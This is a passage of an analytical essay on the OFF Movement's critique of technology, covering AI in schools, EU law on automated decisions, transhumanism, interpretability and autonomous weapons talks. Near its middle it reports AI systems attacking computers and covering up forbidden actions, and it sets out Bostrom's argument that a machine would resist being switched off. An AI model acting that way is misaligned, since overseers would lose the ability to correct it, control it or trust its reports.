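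This is good evidence that easy answers can prevent learning and that design matters, which counts against a blanket objection to classroom technology. In *Let's Reconsider the Digitalisation of Education*, to which Hidalgo contributed, the OFF Movement objects that devices solve problems for pupils and weaken their sense of effort. The ordinary chatbot did something like that, but the version with hints did no measurable harm. Its users still learned no more than students with books, despite very high practice scores.

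Good work done with a tool is weak evidence of learning. 421's *How to avoid losing cognitive sovereignty* describes a review of 69 experiments in which ChatGPT improved students' performance while reducing their mental effort. Less effort is not always a loss, since a calculator reduces it too. A column in Invertia, *Inteligencia artificial y educacion* (2025), presents as proof a survey that associates frequent AI use with lower critical-thinking scores, but people who already dislike thinking things through may use AI more.

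The rest of the Manifesto's list has mixed support. Its notes cite a report by the security company Kaspersky on forgotten telephone numbers, which shows that people stopped memorising numbers their phones would keep, but not that they had lost the ability to. The evidence on orientation is stronger. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that drivers who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they navigated unaided. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used satellite navigation most in between had declined more.

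The weakest evidence concerns intelligence as a whole. Gutiérrez-Lorca cites a review by Dutton and Lynn (2016) of countries where IQ scores had started to fall after rising for decades. The Manifesto's notes list a *Forbes* article that discusses the fall alongside the rise of technology. In Norway, however, the decline began too early for smartphones to have started it. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) used military records to show that scores peaked among men born around 1975, who took the test in the early to mid-1990s, more than a decade before Apple released the first iPhone in 2007. The study found the same decline between older and younger brothers, which points to an environmental cause, perhaps schooling or how they spent their free time. Norwegian teenagers of the 1990s had no apps to delegate their thinking to, though television and video games could still be involved.

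### European law and the remedies

The OFF Movement refuses in its Manifesto to accept that machines should classify people and deny them resources on opaque grounds that they cannot appeal. European law already gives some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

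The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company might have an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the human role more directly. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them be able to understand their limits, override them and interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. This closely resembles Hidalgo's "off" button, but it is for the operator rather than the person being assessed. The Act also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That warning may not help much, since Vaccaro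 and colleagues found that people often make a good system's decisions worse.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Someone whom an algorithm rejects in late 2026 can more safely rely on Article 22, which does not depend on that timetable. But the Commission's proposals would loosen Article 22 somewhat by letting companies automate decisions necessary for a contract even where a person could have made them.

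The Manifesto also asks technology companies to share data so that outsiders can study their algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year and to give data to approved researchers who study risks to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Access to platforms' data would let researchers check what happens on phones, which the browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not reach. These rules don't cover a bank's credit model or a court's risk tool, because neither is a large online platform.

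For those, the Movement wants wider use of procedures that check whether an algorithm is ethically appropriate. An auditor could have calculated every number in the table above, but would have had to decide which error rate should be equal before certifying the tool as fair. A parliament or court should make that choice openly, before the auditor starts work.

The last remedy is the right to disconnection. In *The “right to disconnect”*, the Digital Freedom Fund distinguishes two versions. One would keep unconnected products available as connected ones replace them. The other would protect people from being disadvantaged because they are offline, including when others draw negative conclusions from their lack of an online presence. Spanish law already lets most individuals choose whether to deal with public offices electronically.

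A staffed counter would help people who cannot or will not use an app. It would not necessarily free them from algorithms, because the clerk may enter their paper forms into the same program that scores everyone else's applications.

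## Transhumanism, solutionism and the loss of human control

Handing a decision to an algorithm can make sense when people decide badly. Solutionism, the belief that every human problem has a technological solution, can go further. Gutiérrez-Lorca writes that its advocates promise to solve people's problems but seem to treat the human being as the real problem.

Removing people from a task because they make mistakes does harm when they needed to do the task themselves. Engineers trying to reduce a city's road deaths might find that drivers' mistakes cause most crashes and propose driverless cars. This does little harm, because people travel to reach a destination, and passengers still reach it. A school that wants better essays could likewise find that pupils make all the mistakes and have a program do the writing. The essays would improve, but the school only wanted them because writing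 teaches pupils to think.

Hidalgo may have attacked solutionism when it was already losing ground. In *Algoritmos iliberales*, the Spanish sociologist César Rendueles and his co-author Araya Peralta write that hopes of digital technology solving social problems without politics ended at the close of the 2010s. But companies still make such promises, and a school or ministry can act on them even if the public doesn't believe them.

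### Homo reductus and the useless class

Gutiérrez-Lorca asks whether people will become *homo reductus*, human beings left with a few specific tasks, if the solutionists win. He gives no page number for the phrase, so it may be his own or Hidalgo's. He also asks what will happen to people who cannot adapt, and answers with Harari's term "useless class".

In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), which Hidalgo cites, Harari argues that specialisation makes people easier to replace because it reduces them to tasks that a machine can learn. To take someone's job, a machine needs only the few abilities that the job requires. Hunter-gatherers needed a great many skills, but a taxi driver or a heart specialist works in a much narrower field. Harari fears that the people machines replace will be unemployable as well as unemployed.

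His argument concerns what employers will pay for. Few would call retired people useless, though no employer pays them, so using the label for people without work already means measuring them as a solutionist would. The OFF Movement avoids this in its Manifesto by objecting to "criteria based exclusively on optimisation" that push people aside and deprive them of what makes life meaningful. By that standard, someone with a well-paid job approving a machine's decisions could still be a *homo reductus*. An income from the state would help people who cannot find work, but it would not give this person any decisions to make.

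### When some people merge with machines

Transhumanists want to improve people rather than replace them. Gutiérrez-Lorca mentions that the book discusses transhumanism but does not describe Hidalgo's case against it. In the later Manifesto, the OFF Movement argues that if part of humanity chooses to merge with machines, everyone else will lose their free choice, because they will have to do the same or submit to that group's power.

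Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, each worth €50,000 to whoever gets it. If they all have the same chance, an application is worth €5,000 on average. A company starts selling a memory implant that costs €3,000, counting the risk of surgery, and employers prefer applicants who have one. If only ten people buy it, they get all the jobs, and the others have no chance unless they buy it too. Even when everyone else has one, it is worth paying €3,000 for a one-in-ten chance of €50,000. Once all 100 have the implant, they have the same chances as before, but each is €3,000 worse off. They all chose to buy it, but they would all have preferred that the company had never sold it.

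The result changes if the implant is useful apart from the competition. If a better memory is worth €4,000 to its owner, all 100 end up €1,000 better off. Like such an implant, literacy is useful in itself. Employers expect it and people who cannot read have few options, but hardly anyone treats this as an argument against schools. The Movement's objection therefore works best against improvements whose advantage disappears once everyone has them. Unlike literacy, though, an implant has a maker who could charge for updates, stop supporting it or leave out an "off" button, which should matter to Hidalgo.

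Losing a job would not by itself put people without implants under the power of those who have them. That would happen only if people with implants controlled things everyone else needs and used their lead to buy each new improvement before others could afford the previous one. A law could interrupt this process. American law already forbids employers to use genetic information in hiring, and a similar rule could stop them from explicitly requiring implants. Employers would still notice who remembered more, however, and could favor them.

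### What transhumanists reply, and what is possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known transhumanists, argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhancements should be widely available and that people should have broad discretion over which ones to use on themselves. A ban on the memory implant would restrict freedom too, including the freedom of people losing their memory to disease.

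In *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003), Bostrom separates enhancements that only put one person ahead of another, such as extra height, from those that are good in themselves, such as health, and sees little reason to promote the former. To limit inequality, he suggests that governments could subsidise enhancements or provide them free to children of poor parents. This answers much of the Movement's objection in principle, but a better memory both enriches a life and helps a person win jobs, so in practice a government would have to judge which effect was larger.

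The philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez discusses access to human enhancements in a 2025 interview with Catalán, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*. Transhumanists expect prices to fall, as they did for mobile phones, until public health systems can offer enhancements to everyone. Diéguez replies that by then a wealthy elite would have turned its economic advantages into biological ones. He opposes both a free market in enhancements and a total ban.

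Diéguez thinks some of the technology is realistic. Researchers have rejuvenated mice, though trials in humans have had modest results so far. Brain–machine interfaces help people with severe paralysis communicate through computers, and he expects electrodes placed on the skull to let people control their phones by thought. He considers uploading a mind to a machine science fiction and expects it to stay that way. A memory implant is closer to reality. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, and improved their recall by about 35% by stimulating their brains with patterns from their own brain activity. This is still far from a product that a healthy job applicant would buy.

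He also agrees with transhumanists that human beings have no fixed essence that technology must never alter. This is awkward for the OFF Movement, which wants to protect "the unique nature of human beings" but does not define it. Diéguez told Catalán that societies should agree on what they value in being human and revise their criteria as technology and attitudes change. The argument about competition is a better basis for limits, because it holds even if human nature can change.

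### The AI race and the warning of extinction

According to Gutiérrez-Lorca, advances in AI and transhumanism have left no room for debate about ethics or transparency because no major power wants to be at its rivals' mercy. Like the job applicants, each government might prefer that everyone slow down but still refuse to do so alone.

"No room" is too strong, since people are debating the race while it continues. The EU has passed its AI Act, and even a leading developer has raised the possibility of slowing down. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building its successors. It also cites a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to coordinate the pace of the most advanced work, but describes that coordination as yet to happen.

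In its Manifesto, the OFF Movement goes beyond the themes that Gutiérrez-Lorca reports from the 2021 book. It argues that machines are becoming more autonomous and increasingly give people orders, and that even their creators are losing the ability to understand them. It warns of a world in which humanity has no place, and possibly of extinction. These are different outcomes, since people could lose all influence over their future and still live comfortably.

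Dependence alone does not lead to extinction. People depend on electricity, and a long power cut could kill many of them, but a power grid does not try to stop engineers from repairing it. For dependence to end in extinction, people would have to let machines control what humans need to survive. The machines would then have to act against people, on their own or on someone's orders, and people would have to notice too late or be unable to stop them. The harm would also have to reach everyone, including people far from any network.

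The Movement describes the dependence, the criminals and terrorists who might exploit it, and the loss of understanding. It does not explain why a machine would turn on people without orders, or how a disaster would reach everyone. On the first question, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If he is right, an "off" button protects people only as long as the machine cannot interfere with it.

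There is some evidence that AI systems act against their developers' wishes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. That makes the missing step more plausible, but killing everyone would require far greater capabilities than breaking into a computer.

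Many researchers take the possibility seriously. In *Whatever the Odds*, the blogger James Henry (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Critics objected that the survey's framing encouraged alarm. Even a neutrally framed survey could show that the worry is common among experts, but it could not supply the steps missing from the Manifesto. Henry also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the danger is credible enough to prepare for whether its probability is 5% or 90%. This is a better argument for the Movement, because people can prepare for a disaster without being certain how it would happen.

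### Whether developers understand their systems

Engineers write the program that trains a large AI model, but not the model's individual rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers. The engineers know how they produced those numbers and can inspect every one, but they often cannot explain why the numbers lead to a particular answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how models work internally. Lindsey writes that it has shifted towards work that could improve safety within about six to eighteen months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read their text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues,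 describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units of a network, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. In an older image-recognition network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary design improvements, they could make sense of 99–100% of them. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to does not yet let anyone predict what the whole model will do in a new situation.

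The Movement is therefore broadly right that developers do not fully understand their systems. Its suggestion that greater complexity must make this worse is less convincing, because the tools for studying models are improving too.

### Do critics give machines too much power?

In an interview in the outlet desdeabajo about his book *Redes vacías* ("Empty Networks", 2026), Rendueles argues that people who expected technology to save society and those who now expect it to cause a catastrophe make the same mistake. Both attribute to machines a power that comes from the social processes around them. He does not mention Hidalgo, but the objection applies to anyone who writes of an "empire of technology".

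It applies well to the claim that machines give people orders. A delivery app may tell a courier where to ride, but a company decided what the app should optimise and what happens to couriers who refuse. It also applies to the idea of a useless class. Rendueles thinks AI attracts so much attention partly because it continues a trend towards insecure work, by pressuring workers to accept what they have before something cheaper replaces them. An employer can use the threat of replacement even before a machine can do the job.

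Rendueles would like governments to use the technology differently. A welfare ministry, for example, could combine its data to identify people who need money and send it to them without requiring any forms. Hidalgo might reply that this requires the kind of central record that makes surveillance easier. Still, the same ability to classify people can be used to give or deny them help, depending on who has it and what their aims are.

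Hidalgo has a good reply to the main objection. On page 37 he blames companies that compete for attention, which is a social explanation. The OFF Movement also rejects technological determinism and asks for democratic control. His argument holds if "technology directs us" is shorthand for companies and governments directing people through technology. But the shorthand can mislead, because a reader who takes it literally may switch off a phone without challenging the company's business model.

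Rendueles's explanation also does not fully account for an AI system that covers up a forbidden action, because its developer did not choose that behaviour. Competition may explain why the company built and released the system, but someone still has to study it to find out why it misbehaved.

### What has become of the proposals

The OFF Movement asks for constitutional and international protection of neuro-rights. These would prohibit reading people's brain activity and collecting the data in ways that could allow interference with their minds. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. UNESCO's member states adopted non-binding ethical standards for neurotechnology in November 2025.

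A complete ban on reading brain activity would also stop paralysed people from using the interfaces Diéguez describes, so the law has to allow consent. But job applicants who cannot find work without the memory implant may sign the consent form, and a right they can waive will not protect them much. Neuro-rights would need to include a rule against employers asking for this consent.

The Movement also wants certain disruptive technologies to pass strict checks before companies can sell them, as medicines do. Diéguez supports strong regulation and points out to Catalán that strict rules have helped aviation. The EU's AI Act partly meets the Movement's demand. It requires checks on high-risk systems before they reach the market, but lets the makers of most of them carry out the checks themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but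 they do not need a licence to release a model.

Medicines are easier to test before release than social networks or chatbots. A drug company can give a pill to half of a group of patients and measure whether they recover. A social network's effects depend on how many of a person's friends use it, so a trial would have to cover whole schools or towns. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use to test, and people keep finding new uses for it. Regulators could still require tests for specific dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, and refuse to approve systems that fail.

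"Technological de-escalation" is the vaguest proposal. The OFF Movement would pursue it where a technology has a "proven negative collective impact" and poses a substantial risk to the population, but it doesn't specify any field. Requiring proof also makes the proposal useless against extinction, which nobody can prove in advance. A limit on the pace of AI development would fit the Movement's aim better, but it would have to rest on evidence of danger short of proof.

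The proposed ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, has come closest to an international negotiation. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on such weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028, while a group of seven countries wanted a draft in 2027.

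Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November, at a conference of the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

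On 21 November the governments agreed to start work on international rules. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to International Law in Switzerland's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a separate treaty without the reluctant powers, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.
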